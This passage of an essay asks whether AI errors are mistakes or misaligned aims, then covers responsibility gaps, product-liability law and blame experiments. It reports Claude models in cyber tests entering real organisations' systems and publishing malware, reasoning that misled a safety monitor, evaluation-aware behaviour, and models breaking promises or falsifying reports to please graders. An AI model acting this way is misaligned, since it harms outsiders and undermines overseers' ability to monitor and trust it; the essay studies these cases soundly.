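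The weak point of this definition is the word "trying", and Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". We cannot simply infer a system's aim from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but people are not trying to maximise it. Here, an aim can mean a stable tendency to steer towards some result, which a machine can have whether or not it is a moral agent.

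### Misinformed models and real targets

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to decide whether its models had made a mistake or pursued a bad aim. It had been testing their hacking skills with exercises in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September it added a fourth case, from January.

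Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first assessment of the incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation.

This resembles the legal plea of mistake of fact. Someone who takes a stranger's coat believing it is their own has not stolen it, because theft requires an intention to take someone else's property. For many other offences, the mistake must also be one a reasonable person could have made. Suppose a warden tells a hunter that the forest is closed to walkers, and the hunter shoots at a moving shape that turns out to be a person. The warden's false information may well excuse him, but much less so if he had seen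 a red jacket and heard voices. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a hunter can be reckless even if he thinks the shape is probably a deer.

By September Anthropic had withdrawn its July reading and decided that its models were more like the hunter who heard voices. It described two forms of misalignment. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Recklessness is a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

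The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in the public repository that supplies most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of output the model had received, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence when it saw each piece separately, but not during the task.

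The researchers also edited the record just before the model committed to its plan and reran it from there. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model said it was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. Adding a line that explicitly said the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

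These reruns are strong evidence against calling the harm a mistake. A false belief excuses an act only if the act depended on it, and here a serious possibility of real harm barely changed the behavior. Certainty of real harm did change it, so "reckless" fits better than "malicious".

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Since the model already knew the company was real, further evidence of this had no effect in reruns. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped it altogether. Of all the incidents, this looks most like an honest mistake,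 though a lawyer might call the model's belief honest but unreasonable. Anthropic still judged the behaviour reckless, because the model asked whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. The conduct was still misaligned on Christiano's definition, under which an aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, including when to stop and ask. The people who set the exercise wanted the hidden data only as part of a test and never wanted anyone to attack a real company for it. A system that pursues only the data therefore has too narrow an aim, even though its operator assigned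 the task. The models were wrong about the facts, and they also gave too little weight to the possibility that they were wrong.

A separate case makes the misinformation look less important. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

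Anthropic's remedies address both mistakes and bad aims. It tightened the controls around its tests, which would have prevented the September report's four incidents regardless of the models' aims. It also brought back some training exercises that it had left out of the final Mythos 5. In these exercises, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting that and stopping. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version of the model trained with more exercises of this kind had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released version. There would be little reason to expect this training to help if the only problem had been a false belief about the network.

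### Consistent errors and scattered errors

One run cannot show whether a harmful action was a fluke. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times over and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. If a model picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question 30 times out of 30, its error is all bias. If it picks different options from one attempt to the next, part of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model with a total error of 0.20, of which 0.15 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

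They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all much weaker than the models in the 2026 incidents. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. Because this could have been due to hard questions taking longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

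Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Variance and bias, the two parts of the error, also respond to different remedies. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Averaging is rarely possible for an agent acting in the world, since it often cannot undo an action and try again.

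The blogger RobertM sharply criticized the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He points out that the study measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which doesn't show how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" by this definition, although it hardly ever errs, and nobody should infer that it can't pursue a goal. RobertM also argues that the results on model size count somewhat against the claim that larger models are less coherent. One of the study's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, answered that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. This fairly answers the argument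 that better models must also fail more consistently, but it isn't enough to support the larger conclusion about what kind of accident to expect. The comparison of long and short attempts also has a weakness. On some questions, a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, which would scatter the answers whatever model was reasoning.

The most serious problem in telling mistakes from aims is that a model can be biased without having a bad aim. A model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it every time without aiming at anything, so its error fits neither side of the contrast that Hägele and colleagues drew, in a blog post on the study, between incoherence and "systematic misalignment". RobertM similarly argues that the small models in one of the experiments made consistent errors because they lacked ability. Hägele and colleagues also say that their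 tasks involved no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would come to dominate the error as models improve.

### Models that aim at the grader

Apollo Research and OpenAI studied that gap. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act identically, so a perfect test record cannot show which one the developers have.

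In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as articles and company memos, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The documents had to set the grader against the leadership because a model that learns only that the grader likes something may infer that everyone else likes it too, and do it for their sake.

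The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose whether to break that promise to finish a programming task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar when the model had to choose whether to falsify a report.

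The method also worked on models whose habits the researchers already knew. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on its tests shifted by 86. But the evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. A null result on a new model would also be hard to interpret, because the model might not have absorbed the documents.

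This is consistent with the finding about scattered errors, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a clear right answer. On such tasks, a model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what people want aim for the same response. Højmark and colleagues created situations in which the two aims required different responses.

### How to tell a slip from an aim

**Repetition** can help distinguish a mistake from a bad aim, since a slip should vary from run to run and an aim should recur. Reruns can also correct a false impression. An internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack on its own when it recognised a real company, which in July looked like good judgement. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But a repeated error can also come from ignorance, as when the robot with the bad map blocks the same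 ramp on every visit. Nor does a low rate of bad behaviour make each instance a slip, because an aim may show only in certain circumstances. And if a rerun starts in the middle of an incident, the model may just be continuing the behaviour already in the record.

**Sensitivity to correction** seems to be better evidence of whether an agent made a mistake or had a bad aim. An assistant who mistakenly bought apples instead of oranges will buy oranges once somebody explains. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since. A person who needed the same reminder every few minutes would not seem merely misinformed. But compliance proves little about a model's aims, because a correction also reveals what the overseer wants to see, and a model that seeks approval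 will comply for that reason. Failure to improve can also come from a lack of ability rather than a bad aim.

Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect, but Anthropic later wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they were based on what Claude said. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the exchange as private. The model's written reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous conduct. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the reasoning, and about 50% when it had only the actions and their results. Tools that read a model's internal activity found weak signs of unspoken doubt about the simulation, but these tools can produce false explanations.

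**Changing the incentives** comes closest to testing an aim directly. The experiment with the promise did this by reversing what the grader supposedly rewarded. Anthropic ran a simpler test, telling its internal research model that it could quit without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. In the real incident it had gone on to attack outsiders, so the pressure to finish seems to explain the attack better than any wish to break in.

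Even this test fails if the model recognises it. Højmark and colleagues found models that sided with users over the grader because they had guessed that the test would reward doing so. Anthropic met a related problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were fake, and this time they were right. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training, in which case it should last, or from the models' awareness that they are being evaluated, in which case it could disappear once they are deployed.

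## Who is at fault when a machine errs?

A human mistake made it possible for the Claude models in Anthropic's tests to reach real companies, whatever the models were trying to do. Many machine errors similarly result from a map entry, setting or rule that a person made. An error is harder to treat as the makers' ethical failure when the machine learned the behaviour while in use and nobody chose it.

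### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody can justly be blamed for some errors of learning machines. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary devices, the instructions determine who has control. You are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle normally, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects that.

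Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but it cannot predict what a particular elevator will do on a given afternoon. The system learns by trial and error, so its makers have to permit errors. The building's owner only switched the system on. Since neither had control, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either.

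In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. In his example, an aircraft run by an AI system bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and does so knowingly rather than by mistake. Blaming the programmers would be fair only if they had been negligent, and they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. The commander accepted some risk, as an artillery officer accepts that shells go astray, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. The weapon itself cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes too many of his own decisions for the commander to be in control but understands too little to deserve blame. He holds that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, and concludes that deploying such weapons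 would be unethical, even though none of the people who deploy them deserves blame for the particular killing.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it". He says errors are unavoidable in systems that learn by trial and error, so anyone who releases one knows that it will err, though not when or how. Matthias replies that knowing how 97% of elevators perform is no guarantee against errors and doesn't answer the question of responsibility. But we hold people responsible for statistical risks all the time. If a firm sells fireworks knowing that one in ten thousand will go off in somebody's hand, it cannot name the victims in advance, but we would still hold it responsible for the decision to sell. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it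 if the manual hid its dangers.

### Tracing, narrowing or accepting the gap

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility to the point where people delegate a task. In one of her examples, a good care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt to each person. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Although nobody foresaw this combination, Porter attributes the injury to the people who delegated the lifting, both the staff who put the robot to work and the people who designed and approved it for that use. They gave up control and knowledge of the robot's individual movements when they delegated the task.

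Attributing the injury to them makes it fair to judge their conduct by it, but doesn't by itself make them blameworthy. Porter blames them if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the robot's purpose didn't justify imposing the risk on people. Tom's care home might escape blame because sparing frail residents and exhausted staff is a good purpose. A company that accepted the same risk to deliver snacks two minutes sooner probably wouldn't.

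This account assumes that control over the decision to delegate can substitute for control over what happens next. Porter acknowledges that this is an exception to the usual conditions of control and knowledge, and a critic can fairly ask what justifies it besides the wish to find somebody responsible. The best answer seems to be that a machine, unlike a competent adult, cannot take on any of your responsibility when you hand it a job, so you keep your full share.

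*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli, Porter and colleagues, 2019) treats the responsibility gap as something designers can widen or narrow. It has the same causes as the gap between what designers intend and what they manage to specify: unpredictable surroundings, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to that system. For example, a car's image classifier might rate an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it might rate the object 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign. No designer could foresee that particular switch, but designers can confine the car to streets for which they have detailed maps and test data, restrict what the learned components decide, and check those components' output against other sensors. These measures all cost money or make the car less useful.

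On this view, how well a company can foresee and control what its machine does depends partly on how much it spends. "We couldn't have predicted it" is a weak excuse from a company that chose a cheaper machine over a more predictable one. It is a better excuse when no affordable design would have helped, so the proposal narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, will fail somebody whatever she does. She can persuade herself that the choice wasn't tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it to a machine may do less harm than passing it to a colleague, because the machine won't feel guilty. This helps only if nobody then insists that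 a person bear the guilt.

Danaher assumes that more foresight and control would not help, since a doctor who knew everything would still face the same choice, so his argument is a poor defence of errors. Suppose a triage program chooses the 50-year-old because it misread a digit in the other patient's record. That choice wasn't tragic, and the other patient's family can complain as they would about any other mistake. Danaher claims only that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and he acknowledges the worry that people will use machines to escape their duties. A hospital could do this by writing the criteria and then blaming the program for applying them.

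Danaher also surveys other positions. Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap, because either responsibility traces back to people or the demand for a culprit was misplaced. A European Commission report on driverless cars distinguishes between having nobody to blame and having nobody to pay damages. Someone injured by a machine's error may care mostly about the damages, and the law can require payment without proof that anyone was at fault.

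### One collision under three rules

In another of Porter's examples, Jacinta's self-driving car turns down a street where trees cast striped shadows across the road. A small child runs out from behind parked cars. The sensors miss the child for a few seconds, the car asks Jacinta to take over too late for her to do so, and it hits and injures the child. Suppose also that an attentive human driver would have seen the child and stopped.

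**Negligence** is the usual basis for suing a driver. The injured person has to prove that the driver owed them a duty of care, broke it and so caused the damage. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) note in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* that the duty is rarely in dispute. Jacinta had no time to act, so the child's family would have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) explain in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* that this is difficult because negligence usually means failing to guard against foreseeable harm, and these systems behave in ways their makers didn't foresee. They suggest looking for fault in what developers control, such as how thoroughly they test a system and what they tell buyers about its limits. The family has a good case if the engineers never tried the car under trees, but will probably lose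 if they tested it on thousands of shaded streets and found no problem, even though the car made an error.

Under **strict product liability**, the court examines the car instead of the engineers' conduct. A manufacturer has to pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it took all reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. People can reasonably expect a self-driving car to notice a child in the shade, so the careful manufacturer would probably have to pay. It has a defence if it can prove that nobody, inside or outside the company, could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available.

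The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman propose a **computer driver**, a legal fiction that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. A court would ask whether the car drove at least as carefully as an attentive and unimpaired person would have in the same circumstances. If it did not, the computer driver would be negligent and the manufacturer would pay. According to AutoVision News, Koopman has urged lawmakers to adopt such a duty. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) argues that this approach suits everyday crashes better than product liability alone. A victim's family would need evidence about the driving, as after any other crash, rather than an expert's account of a neural network. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen and Koopman add that a statute creating the computer driver would keep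 liability with the American states, which already regulate drivers, when equipment replaces the human driver.

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman propose rules for when responsibility passes between computer and human, so that manufacturers cannot use the complexity of a handover to escape blame. Without such rules, a manufacturer could program its cars to hand over control just before every crash and then hold the driver responsible.

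The results under the three rules depend on why the car hit the child:

| What happened | Negligence by the manufacturer | Strict product liability (EU rules) | Computer driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer knew that striped shadows confused the sensors and sold the car anyway. | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Careful testing missed a flaw that science could have revealed. | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
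| Nobody could have discovered the flaw with existing knowledge. | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| The car worked properly, but the child ran out too late for any driver to stop. | Not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |

So an error can create liability under both alternatives even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. The computer-driver rule, although it uses the word "negligence", is stricter than strict liability when nobody could have discovered the flaw, but more lenient when the car could have avoided a crash that no human driver could. Suppose the car's radar detected the child behind the parked cars and the software ignored the signal. No human driver could have seen the child, so the computer driver wasn't negligent, but a court might still find the car defective.

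A good safety record doesn't excuse negligent driving by an autonomous car either. Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligent driving as a requirement separate from causing less harm overall. The same rule applies to human drivers, who can't defend running a red light by pointing to thirty years without an accident.

Negligence in this sense needn't involve any moral failure. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she was doing her best. Lord Denning said she was liable in law but not morally at fault. A finding that a computer driver was negligent shows even less about its makers' morals, because it concerns how the car drove, not how they built it.

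### The law in December 2026

The revised EU Product Liability Directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so as of 5 December it covers no machine yet. Sidewalk robots already in use remain under the 1985 rules.

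The directive expressly defines software as a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that one of its recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is due to software it still controls, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Matthias's elevator company could no longer escape liability just by saying that the elevator had changed its own settings. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect once the injured person shows that one is likely, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

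Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for financial losses, and that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its agent. The companies whose systems Claude models entered would have no claim under the directive. A wheelchair user whom a robot keeps in the road could claim only if she were injured or suffered another of the listed kinds of damage.

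The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which might have covered more, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, and that one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act is enough. Until they agree on new rules, national law still governs negligence claims.

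The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. The government is bringing it into force in stages and, as of 2025, aimed to finish in the second half of 2027. The Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard close to Widen and Koopman's. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, and the company responsible for the car answers to the regulator. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the regulator false safety information. Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays victims first and can then recover the money from whoever is liable. Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* approves of sparing the human driver and contrasts this with the United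 States, where courts have faulted backup drivers for crashes caused by the machine.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The SAFE AI Act, which has backers from both parties, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This could cover the companies that Claude models entered. The bill's outline was released on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), and it was still a discussion draft on 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Almost every error is unintended, so if the final text includes no test of reasonable care, developers would have to pay even for errors that no care could have prevented. Another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu,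 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). For now, American victims depend mainly on state law.

### When an error reveals a maker's ethical failure

A court order to pay doesn't show that a company did wrong. Smart and colleagues quote the law professor David Vladeck's reasons for strict liability: innocent victims deserve redress, companies can spread the cost through their prices, everyone avoids expensive arguments about fault, and predictable rules may encourage innovation. These reasons apply even to a company that did everything right. And a company that isn't legally liable may still have wronged the woman in the road.

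An error is most clearly an ethical failure when the company already knew about the fault. A company may not know that its map is wrong until a robot blocks a ramp, but once somebody complains, every further blocked ramp on that corner is partly the company's choice. The company doesn't have to fix every known fault at once, since some are trivial and some repairs create worse problems. But if it leaves one unfixed, it needs a reason that it could give to the people who bear the risk.

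Skipping verification or validation is also an ethical failure if people could get hurt. Smart and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. They suggest that the designers may not have considered people who sleep on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or America. If the company was selling the machine to Korean homes, somebody should have asked how people sleep there, and failing to ask would have been just as wrong if nobody had been hurt.

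A single error is only weak evidence that a manufacturer skipped its checks. Suppose one manufacturer in ten skips a certain test, and its cars make a particular error five times as often as other cars. If a car makes that error, the chance that its manufacturer skipped the test is (0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1), or about 36%. The error is a good reason to ask for the test records, but on these numbers the manufacturer probably ran the test.

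A misleading claim can turn an otherwise excusable error into an ethical failure, because people rely on it when they decide how closely to watch the machine. Smart and colleagues prefer specific warnings, such as that a car is unpredictable off paved roads, to a broad disclaimer that it may behave unexpectedly. The broad disclaimer is true of every robot, so the owner can't learn from it what to avoid. Sparrow thinks an army that knows a weapon's limits takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. But even a good warning reaches only the buyer, and the child who ran into the road did not know the limits described in Jacinta's manual.

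Sometimes none of these explains the error. The manufacturer had no warning, ran the tests a careful company would run, and described the car honestly. The car's failure to see the child is then not an ethical failure by the manufacturer. Someone could still object to the decision to put a fallible car on the road at all, but that is a separate complaint from one about the error. The manufacturer would fail ethically if it left the same flaw in all its other cars after the crash.

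## Do people judge machine errors as moral failures?

Many people would blame the car itself for the harm to the child in the shaded street, even though no court would let the family sue it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had played a part in an unintended harm, such as lost data or a faked kidnapping. Of these, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system. Unless those jurors were using the word "fault" loosely, the philosophers who deny that a machine can do wrong disagree with a sizeable minority of the public.

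### The robot in the potato field

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, examined whether people mean it when they blame machines. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or an AI-driven robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season followed and many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Each participant read one of the 12 versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

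Participants thought the action was about equally wrong whoever did it. The agent's knowledge had a large effect on ratings of both wrongness and blame, while the outcome had very little. For wrongness, the effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.19 for knowledge and 0.02 for outcome. Participants attributed roughly as much knowledge to the robot as to the human. They also gave the two similar ratings for desire to pollute the water, but these ratings were all below the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants didn't think anyone wanted the pollution.

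People often say that a car "wants" to change lanes without believing that it wants anything. To test whether people also speak metaphorically when they say a robot knows something, Stuart and Kneer asked participants to rate four wordings: that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in scare quotes), had information, or was aware. If participants were speaking metaphorically, they should have preferred the cautious wordings for the robot, but they did not. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people ascribe real knowledge to robots. Participants rated each wording separately and never had to choose among them, so I would give this result less weight than Stuart and Kneer do if knowledge did not also have a large effect on blame.

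Participants had also already read that Jarvis knew, so their agreement may show only that people accept what they read in a story. Wording can change such results. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants saw more intention behind a human's action when it had bad consequences. Once the researchers removed mental language from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility, participants saw more intention when the consequences were good, for both humans and robots.

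Oddly, Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people look for a human who can answer for it. The effect is fragile. It was barely statistically significant when the robot knew of the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when the robot did not (p = 0.078). A second experiment, in Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, used a similar story with 347 participants and did not reproduce the effect.

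In that experiment the robot always knew of a 20% risk of pollution, but its abilities varied. The simplest version had concepts such as potato and yield but not human health. More advanced versions also had the concept of human health and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the others but considered its action just as wrong. They also thought the farming company had acted less recklessly and less wrongly when it used an advanced robot. Kneer and Stuart worry that companies could reduce their own blame by using advanced robots, although the drop in blame for the company was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

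### Intentions and outcomes

The best-known claim in this field is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. It comes from Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, who ran dozens of experiments with 5,904 Americans. Some participants read that a person had done something, and others read that a machine had done the same thing. From their ratings, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted a formula for perceived wrongness (W) in terms of perceived harm (H) and perceived intention (I). Leaving out constants and differences between individuals, it comes to:

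- for machines, W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI
- for humans, W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

When people see no intention, I is zero and only the first term remains, so each extra unit of harm adds almost twice as much wrongness for a machine as for a human. When they see full intention, harm counts about equally for both (0.648 and 0.695). Most errors are unintended, so if the formula is right, people are much less willing to excuse a machine's accident than a person's. Judging only by outcome would make every harmful error a moral failure, much as Floridi and Sanders's threshold does.

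Intent also matters when people judge machines. The model's term that combines harm and intention is substantial for machines as well as humans, although Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes intent as "irrelevant" in judgments of machines. Harm matters in judgments of humans too, where it alone explains over 40% of the variation in wrongness. Hidalgo and colleagues call their slogan a simplification and one of the model's assumptions "heroic". People in their experiments also judged humans more harshly than machines for biased hiring and promotion decisions.

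In the potato experiment, by contrast, the robot's knowledge affected people's judgments and the outcome hardly did. This difference may be partly because Hidalgo and colleagues asked how harmful an action was, and a participant could count a serious risk as harmful even if nobody got hurt. Stuart and Kneer varied the actual damage while keeping the action the same, which tests the effect of outcomes more directly, though they used only one story. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) tries to explain the pattern by how much agency people perceive in a machine. If that explanation is right, the pattern could change as machines become more capable.

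Earlier experiments used dilemmas. In 2015 Malle and colleagues described a runaway mine train that would kill four people unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverted it towards one. Participants blamed the human for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found a slight difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

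Stuart and Kneer also describe a later experiment from Malle's group, in which an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot had to decide whether to launch a missile strike. The strike would hit a terrorist compound but might kill a child, and cancelling it risked a terrorist attack. About 72% of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally, and 51% the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norms to all three, but the decision affected their blame differently for humans and machines. The researchers attribute this to people less readily placing a machine within a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify its choice. Neither dilemma involves a mistake, so we learn more from them about which choices people want machines to make than about how people treat errors.

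### Who else gets the blame

Most real errors also involve people. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when a human driver and an automated one both err, people blame the automated one less. In the experiments behind it, participants read about cars with a main driver and a standby driver, in which a pedestrian died because neither swerved. On a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. But the gap was under 3 points when the researchers presented the crash as a newspaper report to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. When only one driver erred, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

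Newer results are mixed. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found in three studies that blame depended on whether the human or the machine had broken a norm, and that more blame for one meant less for the other. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person.

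Whether people judge an AI agent's error as a moral failure seems to depend on who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told about 160 British and American participants that an AI had hacked bank accounts after interacting with a user. They varied how much the user had asked for and had participants rate blame from 0 to 100.

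| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking. | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking. | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and power. | 49 | 73 |

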